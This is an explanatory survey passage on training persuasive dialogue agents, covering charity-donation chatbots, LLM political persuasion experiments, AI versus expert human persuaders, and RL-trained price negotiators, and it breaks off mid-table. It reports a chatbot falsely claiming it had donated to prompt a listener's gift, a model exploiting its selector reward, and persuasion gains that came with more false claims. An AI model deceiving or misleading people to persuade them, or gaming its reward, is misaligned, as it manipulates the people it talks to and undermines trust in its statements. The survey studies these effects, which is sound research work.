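Wang and colleagues labelled the persuaders' sentences in 300 conversations with ten strategies, seven types of appeal and three types of question. They used logistic regression on 252 listeners to test whether each strategy was associated with a donation of any size. A positive coefficient means that listeners were more likely to donate when persuaders used the strategy.

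| Strategy | What the persuader does | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | Gives reasons why a donation will help | 0.06 |
| Emotion appeal | Evokes empathy, anger or guilt | 0.03 |
| Credibility appeal | Cites the charity's record or website | −0.11 |
| Foot-in-the-door | Starts with a small request | 0.06 |
| Self-modelling | Says that they will donate too | −0.02 |
| Personal story | Describes someone's experience of giving or being helped | 0.36 |
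| Donation information | Explains how to donate | 0.31 |
| Source-related inquiry | Asks whether the listener knows the charity | 0.11 |
| Task-related inquiry | Asks for the listener's opinion or interest | −0.004 |
| Personal-related inquiry | Asks about the listener's own experience | 0.02 |

Only donation information had a statistically significant association with donating, at the 5% level. Personal stories had a larger coefficient, but persuaders seldom told them, so the estimate is less certain. Even the significant result is weak evidence. If none of the ten strategies were associated with donating, ten independent tests at this level would still produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time.

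Even a real association would not show that explaining the procedure makes people give. Wang and colleagues point out that listeners who already want to donate are more likely to ask how. Suppose 50 of 100 listeners have decided to donate before the procedure comes up, and 40 of them ask about it and hear the explanation. The other 50 give nothing, and 10 of them hear the explanation without asking. Then 80% of those who hear the explanation donate, compared with 20% of the rest, even though the explanation changed nobody's mind.

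The bias can also hide a strategy's benefit. If persuaders mention the charity's record mainly when a listener sounds doubtful, credibility appeals will appear in many failed conversations even if they win over some of the doubters. Wang and colleagues assigned the roles at random but let the persuaders choose their own strategies. Measuring a strategy's effect would require assigning it at random too.

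Wang and colleagues also looked for strategies that suited particular people, and found, for example, that emotion appeals were associated with donations among extroverts. But they tested many combinations. For decision-making style, one combination in 20 was significant, which is what chance alone would produce on average. They warn against reading too much into these results.

An imitation model copies strategies according to how often people used them, regardless of how well they worked. Credibility appeals were the most common, making up 30% of the sentences with a strategy label, so a faithful copy would use them most.

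### Repeating the plea and thanking people who refuse

*Alternating Recurrent Dialog Model with Large-scale Pre-trained Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced ARDM, the main imitation model for this task. It uses two copies of the language model GPT-2, one for the persuader and one for the listener, and trains both to give high probability to what people wrote. It receives no strategy labels or information about who donated.

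ARDM predicted the human dialogues much better than TransferTransfo, an earlier imitation model. Its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per word) was 10.1, compared with 19.9 for TransferTransfo. In a test, 14 people talked to both systems ten times and said how much they would donate. The average was $0.81 for ARDM and $0.54 for TransferTransfo. A model that imitates people more accurately may therefore also be more persuasive, although the participants didn't have to pay the amount they named.

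Both systems made mistakes that few people would make. When a listener asked for more information, TransferTransfo repeated the sentence it had just used to describe the charity. When another listener offered $1, it expressed delight and then asked whether they were going to donate anything. Wu and colleagues also found invented facts, such as a relief operation after a hurricane in Hawaii.

In one conversation with ARDM, a listener said they already gave to other charities and didn't want to donate. ARDM kept returning to the request, and after the listener had twice said they would give nothing, it asked how much they would like to donate. The listener answered "$0", and ARDM thanked them warmly.

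When a listener names an amount in the transcripts, the persuader presumably usually thanks them, and ARDM seems to have learned to do this without checking what the amount is. Like Bob's "deal" in the item-division game, this is a failure to imitate people accurately, because the human persuaders knew when someone had refused.

*End-to-End Trainable Non-Collaborative Dialog System* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2019) introduced a model called MISSA to reduce such mistakes. Before each sentence, MISSA generates a label for the sentence's purpose, such as asking for a donation amount or answering a question. It produces several candidate replies, and hand-written rules discard the unsuitable ones.

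Li and colleagues tested MISSA with people on a different task, in which the program had to keep a phone scammer talking without giving away personal details. In one conversation, TransferTransfo gave a credit card number as soon as the scammer asked for it. MISSA first asked why the scammer needed the number, but disclosed it two replies later.

### Rewarding better replies

In *Refine and Imitate*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2020) added reinforcement learning (RL), a filter and a model of an expert's choices to ARDM. They considered a simulated listener as hard to build as the persuader, so their RL works through recorded conversations instead. At each of the persuader's turns, the model writes ten candidate replies, and a program checks them for two faults.

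The first is repetition. The program counts the different words that a candidate shares with an earlier sentence, then divides by the number of different words in the two combined. "Would you like to donate today?" and "Would you like to donate now?" share five of their seven different words, which gives a score of 0.71. A score of 0.5 or more counts as repetition, unless there was a good reason to repeat something, such as a listener asking to hear the information again.

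The second fault is contradiction. The program keeps a record of five facts about the two speakers, including whether the listener has children and whether they want to donate. If the listener has refused to donate, the candidate reply "Thanks for your donation" contradicts the record and fails. In the final system, 9.0% of candidates were repetitive and 6.6% were contradictory.

The reward depends on these checks:

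| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| What the human persuader wrote at this point | 10 |
| A candidate that passes and uses a persuasion strategy | 3 |
| A candidate that passes without using a strategy | 2 |
| A repetitive or contradictory candidate | −2 |

Very long replies incur a penalty of 3. Another penalty, like the one in piKL for Diplomacy, discourages large departures from the initial imitation model.

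After each turn, training continues from what the human persuader wrote, regardless of which candidate reply scored best, so it never includes a listener's response to the model's own reply. This training also used only 35 recorded conversations, far fewer than the thousands of dialogues in the item-division experiments.

Shi and colleagues trained the last component, the selector, to imitate a human expert's choices. The expert read the ten candidate replies for each turn of ten conversations and marked every acceptable one, which took three hours and produced 1,077 labelled replies. The selector, a classifier, matched the expert's labels on 79.4% of the replies held back for testing. At each turn, the finished system writes ten candidates, removes the faulty ones and sends one that the selector classifies as acceptable.

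### The version without reinforcement learning raised more

Shi and colleagues had each system talk to 50 Mechanical Turk workers, who could donate part of their real earnings. The workers learned only at the end that they had been talking to a chatbot.

| Persuader | Conversations | Listeners who donated | Average donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in the 2019 data | 1,017 | 54% | $0.35 |
| ARDM | 50 | 50% | $0.33 |
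| MISSA | 50 | 50% | $0.41 |
| ARDM with the filter | 50 | 57% | $0.38 |
| ARDM with the filter and selector | 50 | 72% | $0.62 |
| ARDM with the filter, selector and RL | 50 | 61% | $0.53 |

ARDM raised about as much as the people it copied, even though it repeated itself. This fits the theory of perfect copying better than the results for the item-division game, where the imitation model did clearly worse than people.

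The full system raised significantly more money than ARDM, and Shi and colleagues present it as their main result. But the version without RL raised the most and persuaded the largest share of listeners. With 50 people per system, the difference between two systems' shares has a standard error of about 9 or 10 percentage points. RL may therefore have made no difference to donations, and there is no sign that it increased them. Reliably detecting an improvement from 54% to 64% would require about 375 people per system.

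The comparison with human persuaders is also rough. The human conversations come from an earlier study with different participants, and Wang and colleagues found that older and more agreeable listeners were more likely to donate. A few more generous people in a group of 50 could account for part of the difference.

RL didn't clearly reduce the faults it penalized. The share of candidates that passed the checks was 84.4% with RL and 85.3% without it, and listeners rated the RL version as more repetitive. They also rated it as more consistent and more persuasive, but they donated less and rated the overall experience slightly lower. A developer who chose between the two versions by their persuasiveness ratings would therefore have picked the one that raised less money.

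### A reward that leaves out the donation

Shi and colleagues used a reward that doesn't depend on the donation. A reply written by a human persuader earns 10 points whether the listener went on to give $2 or nothing, and a new reply can earn at most 3, however persuasive it is. The RL therefore mainly trains the model to imitate the human transcripts again. It also discourages repetition and contradiction, but it doesn't train the model to raise more money.

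The extra point for using a strategy has little support either. Shi and colleagues justify it by citing Wang and colleagues as evidence that strategies such as emotion appeals are effective, but that study found almost no association between emotion appeals and donations across all listeners. The classifier that decides whether a reply contains a strategy also scored only 0.66 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

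The largest improvement came when the researchers added the selector, which was a second round of imitation. The expert judged replies instead of writing them, so this step benefited from the gap between generating and verifying that Swamy and colleagues described, but without RL. The experiment therefore doesn't show that persuaders need training on outcomes, although it combined RL with higher donations than the imitation baselines.

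Shi and colleagues tried using the selector's approval as a reward for RL, but the model learned to exploit it by constantly producing sentences that were common in the data, which the selector tended to approve. The selector was right four times out of five, which can be useful for choosing among ten replies but was not accurate enough for training.

Rewarding donations would also make the model more likely to claim falsely that it had donated. It had already learned to say this by imitating human persuaders, who often say they will donate, and many of whom did. When one listener asked the version with only the filter whether it had donated, it said it had given $1, and the listener then gave $1 too.

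Later work did not necessarily reward systems for the donations they obtained. The survey *The Future of Cognitive Strategy-enhanced Persuasive Dialogue Agents* (2024) describes an RL system with five rewards, for persuasion, emotion, coherence, avoiding repetition, and matching politeness to the strategy, none of which is the amount the listener donated.

### Predicting donations from simulated listeners

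*Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026) includes the donation in the reward. The persuader is an explicit strategy model that chooses among 27 moves, such as a credibility appeal or praise for the listener. Another component usually finds a suitable sentence in the PersuasionForGood transcripts. The listener is the language model Mistral. After each exchange, the system estimates the listener's personality as a list of 81 numbers, which the strategy model can use to choose its next move.

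The reward for each turn is

0.4 × agreement + 0.4 × donation − 0.2 × change of mind

The last term penalizes the persuader when a listener agrees to donate and then backs out, as some people did in the human data. But a simulated listener has no money to give, so Zeng and colleagues trained three small networks to predict the terms from the text of a conversation.

These predictions are poor. On human conversations, the donation network explained 15.5% of the variation in what people gave. The figures were 6.3% for changes of mind and 1.5% for agreement. A network that always predicted the average would score 0%. The reward therefore leaves out most of what determines whether a person donates.

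Each version of the persuader was tested in 240 simulated conversations, with no real people or donations. Versions that used the personality estimates generally earned more reward, and including the change-of-mind penalty reduced the predicted retractions. But the same kind of networks supplied both the training reward and the test scores, so the persuader could have improved its scores by exploiting the networks' errors.

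The simulated listener wasn't always convincing, either. In an example from the paper, the persuader asks how much the listener would like to give. The listener asks in reply whether $2 would "feel comfortable for you", and adds that this could feed five children for a month. Mistral, which was simulating the listener, had generated a line that belonged to the persuader, but the system labelled it as a donation amount.

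### Rewarding changes in a listener's beliefs

A donation or a refusal at the end of a conversation doesn't show which replies helped. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) added a reward after every turn, based on how a simulated listener's beliefs had changed. Its 120 test scenarios came from areas such as healthcare, finance and education, not charity appeals.

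In one scenario, a hospital executive has to persuade a senior doctor to replace a treatment protocol that he helped develop. The listener's instructions include a reason for resisting that the persuader can't see. This doctor distrusts administrators, so the executive's strongest argument, that the hospital needs the change for accreditation, makes him more resistant.

After each of the listener's replies, the training program makes a temporary copy of the conversation and asks the listener three yes-or-no questions. They concern whether the persuader understands the listener's worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the listener has become more open to the proposal. The program reads the probabilities that the language model gives to "yes" and "no" and calculates

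B = average of (p(yes) − p(no)) over the three questions

The belief reward for a turn is half the change in *B*. If *B* rises from −0.6 to 0.2 after the persuader asks about the doctor's concerns, that turn earns 0.4. The persuader never sees the questions or the answers. Because the reward measures change, the persuader gets no credit for a listener who was receptive from the start.

The final decision also affects the reward: full acceptance earns 3 points, conditional acceptance 1, no decision −1 and rejection −3. Another language model reads the whole conversation and adds up to 2 points for good strategy or subtracts up to 2 for bad. Liu and colleagues trained the same small language model with different combinations of these rewards.

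| Training reward | Full acceptance |
|---|---|
| Final decision | 24.2% |
| Final decision and strategy score | 35.8% |
| Belief changes only | 19.2% |
| Final decision, strategy score and belief changes | 52.5% |

Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model that was only prompted, reached 25.8%. Training compares four conversations on the same scenario. When all four end the same way, the final result provides no training signal, but changes in belief can still distinguish between them. The combined reward helped mostly by turning conversations that would have ended without a decision into agreements. It did not reduce outright rejections.

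Rewarding belief alone produced a persuader that made listeners more receptive but often failed to get a full commitment. Doubling the weight on belief in the combined reward had a similar effect, with full acceptance falling to 30.0%. Rewarding progress is therefore useful only if the final outcome still carries the most weight in the reward. This supports the argument for training on outcomes more directly than the charity experiments do.

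But no real person was persuaded in this study either. The trained model also did well with two kinds of simulated listener it had not practised with, reaching 75% and 45% full acceptance, but these were also language models following the same written rules about when to agree. Under these rules, for example, a listener should end the conversation if the persuader keeps repeating the same points, and the persuader is instructed not to do so. Part of the model's success may come from learning these rules, and simulated partners are often more cooperative than people.

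Prompting can produce large gains with simulated listeners without RL. For the charity task, *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (Nozue, Nakano et al., 2026) gave GPT-4o a list of 31 strategies from psychology, economics and communication research and had it choose one before writing each reply. GPT-4o also played the listeners, and 83.3% of them agreed to donate, compared with 55.3% when the persuader had a simple prompt and 76.0% when it had the ten strategies from PersuasionForGood.

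Half of the simulated listeners who began as firm non-donors changed their minds, compared with 8.1% under the simple prompt. Human annotators preferred the conversations with 31 strategies to those with ten in 72.5% of comparisons, but they only read transcripts, and Nozue and colleagues did not ask any of them to donate. The study measured success by stated intention to give, but in the 2019 conversations, more than a third of the people who agreed to donate did not do so.

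## Changing political opinions

The charity experiments could not show how many listeners would have donated without being asked. Political scientists measure persuasion by randomly choosing some voters to have a persuasive conversation and comparing them with similar voters who didn't have one. Their experiments show how effective human persuaders usually are, and these are the people an imitation model would copy.

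### What canvassers achieve

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. They then ran nine new experiments, which increased the evidence on personal contact, such as canvassing, tenfold and also found an average effect of zero.

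Some voters are easier to persuade than others. *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading*, by Kalla and Broockman, describes how the campaign group Working America ran early experiments to find them. In one state, targeting the voters identified this way gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls, experience and intuition. The gain came from choosing whom to talk to, so a model that copied the canvassers' words would not reproduce it.

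A different type of conversation, which encouraged voters to take other people's perspective, had a lasting effect. In Broockman and Kalla's *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), 56 canvassers had these conversations with 501 voters on their doorsteps in South Florida. The Monkey Cage's *How do you soften attitudes about transgender people* (2016) quotes the main result, that one conversation of about ten minutes could markedly reduce prejudice for at least three months. The change was larger than the shift in Americans' attitudes towards gay and lesbian people between 1998 and 2012, according to Science Codex's *Brief face-to-face talk can shift anti-transgender attitudes*.

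The choice of whom to imitate therefore matters a great deal. A developer who recorded ordinary campaign conversations might be copying people who change almost nobody's vote.

### Measuring the effect of a chat

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political positions. Its three experiments involved 42,357 UK adults, some of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations.

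Each participant read a policy, such as cutting UK carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they supported it, thought it was a bad idea and expected it to have good consequences. The researchers reversed the "bad idea" rating and averaged the three. The participant then exchanged messages with a model, for seven turns and nine minutes on average, and answered the same questions again. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the policy using one of eight strategies, such as giving facts, telling stories or appealing to moral values. One strategy told it only to be as persuasive as possible.

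A control group had no persuasive conversation, and most of its members chatted with a model about a topic such as cats or dogs. The effect of persuasion is the difference between the persuaded group's and the control group's average scores afterwards, adjusted for their starting opinions. If the adjusted averages are 70 for the persuaded group and 60 for the control group, the effect is 10 points.

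In the first experiment, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.8 points, while a 200-word message it wrote moved them by 6.1. A month later, the effects were 3.2 and 3.0 points, so the advantage of conversation had almost disappeared.

### Copying successful conversations or choosing replies

Hackenburg and colleagues used the conversations from the first experiment to build more persuasive systems in two ways. The first was filtered imitation. They discarded the weakest models' conversations and predicted each remaining participant's final opinion from their starting opinion, the issue and personal characteristics. They kept the quarter of conversations in which the final opinion exceeded the prediction by the most. Then they trained two versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, to imitate 9,270 of these conversations, in which the persuaders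 were other language models rather than people.

The second method used a reward model, a network that predicts how well a conversation will turn out. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations, including the unsuccessful ones. They cut each conversation off after every turn, so the reward model learned to predict the final change of opinion from the first turn, the first two turns, and so on. They also trained it to predict the participant's next message and ratings of the conversation, which helped prevent overfitting.

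Suppose a participant objects that net zero will raise heating bills. Llama writes 12 possible replies, the reward model predicts the final effect of each, and the system sends the one with the highest predicted effect. Unlike the rollouts in the item-division game, this method doesn't simulate the rest of the conversation.

The table gives the effect of each version in points, with 95% confidence intervals.

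| Version | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Llama, 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No training for persuasion | 5.9 (5.1 to 6.8) | 7.6 (6.9 to 8.4) |
| Imitation of successful conversations | 6.7 (5.9 to 7.6) | 7.8 (7.1 to 8.5) |
| Reward model | 9.0 (8.1 to 9.9) | 9.8 (9.0 to 10.5) |
| Imitation and reward model | 9.1 (8.2 to 10.0) | 9.9 (9.2 to 10.7) |

Across both models, the reward model added 2.32 points (1.89 to 2.75). Imitation added 0.26 points (−0.17 to 0.69), which is compatible with no effect.

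The filter may have failed because whether it kept a conversation depended more on the person than on the arguments. The standard errors for GPT-4o's conversations suggest that final opinions varied by roughly 16 points around the values predicted from starting opinions, while the best and worst of the eight strategies differed by only 3.3 points. If the variation follows a normal distribution, keeping the top quarter of conversations would keep about 29% of those that used the best strategy and 23% of those that used the worst. The imitation model would then be trained on nearly the same mix of strategies as before. The reward model learned from the same noisy outcomes, but it could compare successful conversations with similar ones that failed.

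The comparison was not entirely even, however, because the reward model learned from six times as many conversations and the researchers gave the eight strategies only to the versions without imitation training. In that experiment, the average strategy did about half a point better than the basic instruction. If the imitation models had only the basic instruction, this difference could have hidden a small benefit from imitation training.

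With the reward model, the small Llama was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues infer that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems. This inference goes a little beyond the experiment, because a trained copy of GPT-4o chose the small model's replies.

The researchers couldn't apply imitation training to most of the frontier models because their developers keep the weights private, but they could use a reward model to choose among the models' replies. In the second experiment, the reward model changed persuasion by −0.08 points (−1.05 to 0.88) for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. In the third, which used 20 candidate replies and included Grok-3, it added 0.80 points (0.33 to 1.26). The combined estimate is 0.63 points (0.21 to 1.05), about a quarter of the gain for Llama. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that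 frontier models write more consistent replies, which gives the reward model less variation to choose from.

OpenAI's ordinary updates made more difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers estimate that both used the same amount of computing power in pre-training. They attribute the gain to training done after pre-training, but OpenAI has not published enough detail to show which part of that training was responsible.

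### More claims, and more false ones

The most effective strategy, giving people information, was 2.29 points (1.84 to 2.75) more persuasive than the basic instruction. A strategy based on deep canvassing, the approach of the South Florida canvassers, had the model draw out people's views before it argued, and was 1.53 points less persuasive than the basic instruction. That doesn't show that the canvassers chose badly, because a typed chat about policy is very different from a conversation about prejudice at someone's front door.

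Persuasive conversations also contained more checkable claims, such as statistics or study results. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. With Llama, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at that rate would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain. The reward model must also have rewarded something else, which the study does not identify.

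Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The researchers counted the 81% of claims that scored above 50 as accurate, but some of the changes that made models more persuasive lowered this share.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
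|---|---|---|
| Imitation training, Llama | +0.26 | +4.89 |
| Reward model, Llama | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

Telling the newer GPT-4o to use information also made it less accurate. Only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The reward model did not clearly reduce the accuracy of frontier models, but it also added much less to their persuasiveness.

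The false claims were probably a by-product. When the researchers told the larger Llama to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it did not become more persuasive. So a developer could, in principle, penalize false claims without making a system less persuasive. In the fruit-stand experiment, however, most versions of the seller responded to such a penalty by making no claims of the penalized kind. A political persuader that did the same would lose its most effective strategy.

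The researchers also used a statistical model to predict which 500 conversations would be most persuasive. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. They contained 22.5 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate, or roughly seven false claims per conversation. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, or roughly one false claim.

### Language models against debaters and canvassers

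Those experiments compared language models with each other, while *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people. The study analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether their partner was a person or a program.

The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the policies for the experiment, had three weeks' notice and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. They earned £30 an hour, plus a bonus for each conversation, which averaged about £8.50 and depended on how persuasive they were compared with the AI. The top debater won a further £1,000.

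The researchers also recruited 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations and earned £140 an hour. Two groups of crowd workers took part too, one a random sample and the other the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.

| Persuader | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
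| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Best crowd workers | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

43 debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point (−0.5 to 2.5), which could be due to chance.

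Debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to about 55 words and made it wait 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6).

Hackenburg and colleagues think that speed helps because it lets the AI make more claims. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion.

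But this explanation doesn't fit well with the finding that the coached debaters were as persuasive as the slowed-down AI. The AI made 12 claims per conversation, while the debaters made only four or five, if 1.6 extra claims were a 54% increase. Each claim may be more persuasive when a person makes it, or the number of claims may partly reflect something else, such as how fully a persuader answers objections.

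### Raising money

The last experiment measured donations, as the earlier charity conversations had, but added a control group. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve. Compared with the control group, it raised the average donation by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0), while the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who did gave more.

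This is much better evidence than promises from simulated donors, but the amounts were small. The canvassers also had to type to strangers in a paid survey, where their experience of talking to people in person may have helped them less.

### Should a developer copy the experts?

All the AI persuaders in the 2026 study were general-purpose models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. The researchers describe giving the models instructions, but don't describe any additional training for persuasion. A model can therefore surpass expert persuaders without reinforcement learning that rewards persuasion. But its developer will have trained it on human ratings of its answers, so the result doesn't show that imitation alone is enough.

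Outcomes also influenced the instructions. The researchers told every model to use the information strategy for political opinions because it had changed the most minds in the 2025 experiments. The fundraising instructions were also based on an earlier experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues had in effect chosen an explicit strategy by its results and left the wording to the model.

On these figures, a perfect copy of the coached debaters would be about 4 points less persuasive than a general model with good instructions. Copying only the best individuals wouldn't close the gap, because the highest of 318 estimates for individual persuaders was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

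A model trained to imitate the debaters would also copy limits that don't apply to it. The debaters wrote short messages partly because they had to type during the conversation, with copying and pasting disabled. A model trained on those transcripts would learn to write about 54 words at a time, although it could produce 300 just as easily. Expert transcripts might be more useful for training if the experts had time to write longer replies, or if the developer wanted a system that persuades in short messages. Neither study tested a model trained on expert transcripts, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

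A developer who trains on outcomes instead still has to decide when to measure them. In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). The effects of the AI and the canvassers on donations were no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The 2025 reward model learned to predict opinions immediately after a chat, so it could not favour arguments that people would still find convincing months later.

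## Language models bargaining over prices

General-purpose models changed more political opinions than debaters and canvassers did, apparently without special training in persuasion. But when these models bargain over prices, they still get much worse deals than they could, and a small model with the right training can outperform much larger ones that lack it.

Imitation is still an option for training such a model further, and the demonstrator can be a stronger model instead of a person.

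### Five general-purpose models

Bergemann and colleagues had five models from 2025 bargain over goods from Craigslist and Amazon. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, on the same 600 items, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. The seller posted an asking price, and the two sides then had up to ten rounds to bargain. They made and accepted offers through commands and sent messages separately, so a program could always distinguish binding offers from messages. The instructions advised every model to open ambitiously and to make smaller and smaller concessions.

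The table covers the 400 items for which some price suited both sides. The average share is the surplus share in agreed deals multiplied by the deal rate, so a failed negotiation counts as 0.

| Model | Buyer's share in deals | Buyer's deal rate | Buyer's average share | Seller's average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 43.4% | 66.6% |
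| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 94.4% | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 21.0% | 54.7% |

Bergemann and colleagues conclude that accommodating buyers capture the least surplus and close the fewest deals. They base this on one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its first counter-offers were about as ambitious as the other models', but in each round it then conceded 67% of the gap between its last offer and its limit, compared with 47% for o3. A buyer with a limit of $100 who has just offered $70 would next offer about $90 at Flash's rate and $84 at o3's.

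Quick concessions explain the poor prices better than they explain the failed deals, since a buyer who raises its offers quickly should reach agreement more often. Flash's deals may have failed because it left too early, as its negotiations were the shortest, at 5.7 rounds. Conceding quickly isn't always a weakness. As a seller, o3 conceded faster than any other model, but it opened at three times its reservation price, while the others opened at about twice theirs.

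The best buyer here, o3, had both the highest surplus share and the highest deal rate. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to train a tougher negotiator, but o3's partners were unusually easy to pressure. In negotiations where no price suited both sides, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss 11.5% of the time.

Like the car negotiators that Cosentino and colleagues studied, newer models have failed to turn useful information into better terms. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargain against copies of themselves. In some negotiations, one side knew both reservation prices and the other knew only a range for its partner's. Economic theory predicts that the informed side will get most of the surplus, but the uninformed side got between 58% and 70% of it. The uninformed models usually opened with prices that their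 partners couldn't accept, and the informed models conceded more than they did when both sides knew everything.

### Reinforcement learning on the agreed price

Liu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3 as a buyer, using RL without any imitation of bargaining first. Its reward for a deal is

R = (b − p) / |b − s|

where *b* is the buyer's reservation price, *s* is the seller's and *p* is the agreed price. When some price suits both sides, this is the buyer's surplus share. When none does, every possible deal has a negative reward, which the formula limits to −1. Walkaways earn 0, and breaking the budget or the required format ends the negotiation with −1.

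One test item was a bottle of cologne listed at $70. The buyer's limit was $56 and the seller's was $23.24. Before training, the buyer opened at $50, the seller asked for $60, and the buyer offered $56, calling that its maximum budget. The seller accepted, and the buyer's reward was 0. After training, the buyer opened at $10, moved to $25 and then offered $30, saying it could go no higher. The seller accepted, and the buyer's reward was (56 − 30)/(56 − 23.24) = 0.79.

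The seller made this fairly easy by responding to the $10 offer that it couldn't go below $30. The buyer therefore learned in the first exchange that it could pay less than half the list price.

This seller was an untrained copy of the same model, with a program that stopped it from selling below cost. In each of 60 rounds of training, the buyer held 512 negotiations, eight for each of 64 Amazon products. The training method, GRPO, compares the reward from each negotiation with the average reward from the eight negotiations for the same product.

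Liu and colleagues divide the buyer's progress into four phases. In the first 12 rounds, the buyer learned to open far below its limit instead of close to it. By round 20, it was opening so low that sellers often refused, and the deal rate reached its lowest point. Over the next ten rounds, it raised its opening offers slightly and the deal rate recovered. In the last 30 rounds, it lowered its opening offers again, but the deal rate stayed near 90%.

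They attribute the last phase to better persuasion. But the buyer could also have learned which sequence of prices this particular seller tends to accept, and they did not test this by running the trained buyer without its messages. Still, the buyer learned the ambitious opening through RL within a dozen rounds, whereas Hua and colleagues' smaller model had needed imitation to learn it.

On 128 products held back from training, the trained buyer did far better than any untrained model.

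| Buyer | Average reward | Deal rate | Share in deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B, trained | 0.766 | 92.0% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 0.402 | 91.8% | 43.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (1 trillion parameters) | 0.342 | 91.2% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.112 | 79.3% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, untrained | 0.013 | 73.4% | 23.9% |

The trained buyer and GPT-5.4 closed almost the same number of deals, so the difference in their results comes almost entirely from price. Training also cut the share of negotiations in which the buyer exceeded its budget from 10% to 0.1%.

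When GPT-5.4 played the seller, the trained buyer's reward fell to 0.408. GPT-5.4's own reward as a buyer fell by a larger proportion, from 0.402 to 0.182, so much of the drop comes from facing a tougher seller rather than from the trained buyer having adapted to its training partner. The exact figures are doubtful because Liu and colleagues report 0.408 as both the average reward and the buyer's share in agreed deals, which can't both be right when a quarter of the negotiations failed. If 0.408 is the share in deals, the average reward would be about 0.31, compared with 0.17 for GPT-5.4, so the trained buyer does better on either reading.

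They also told the original seller to behave badly. The trained buyer earned 0.695 from a seller that begged, 0.499 from one that insulted it and 0.117 from one that refused almost every offer. It did better than the untrained models in all three cases, but its low score against the last seller shows how much its success depends on the seller being willing to compromise.

### Imitating a stronger model

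Bergemann and colleagues trained smaller versions of Qwen3, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in two stages. They first had DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, bargain with itself, and trained the small models to imitate a filtered set of these negotiations. They then trained the small models with RL, using GPT-4.1 as the bargaining partner. The table gives the results against GPT-4.1 on the 400 items where a deal was possible. Each cell is the share in deals multiplied by the deal rate.

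| Model and role | Before training | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
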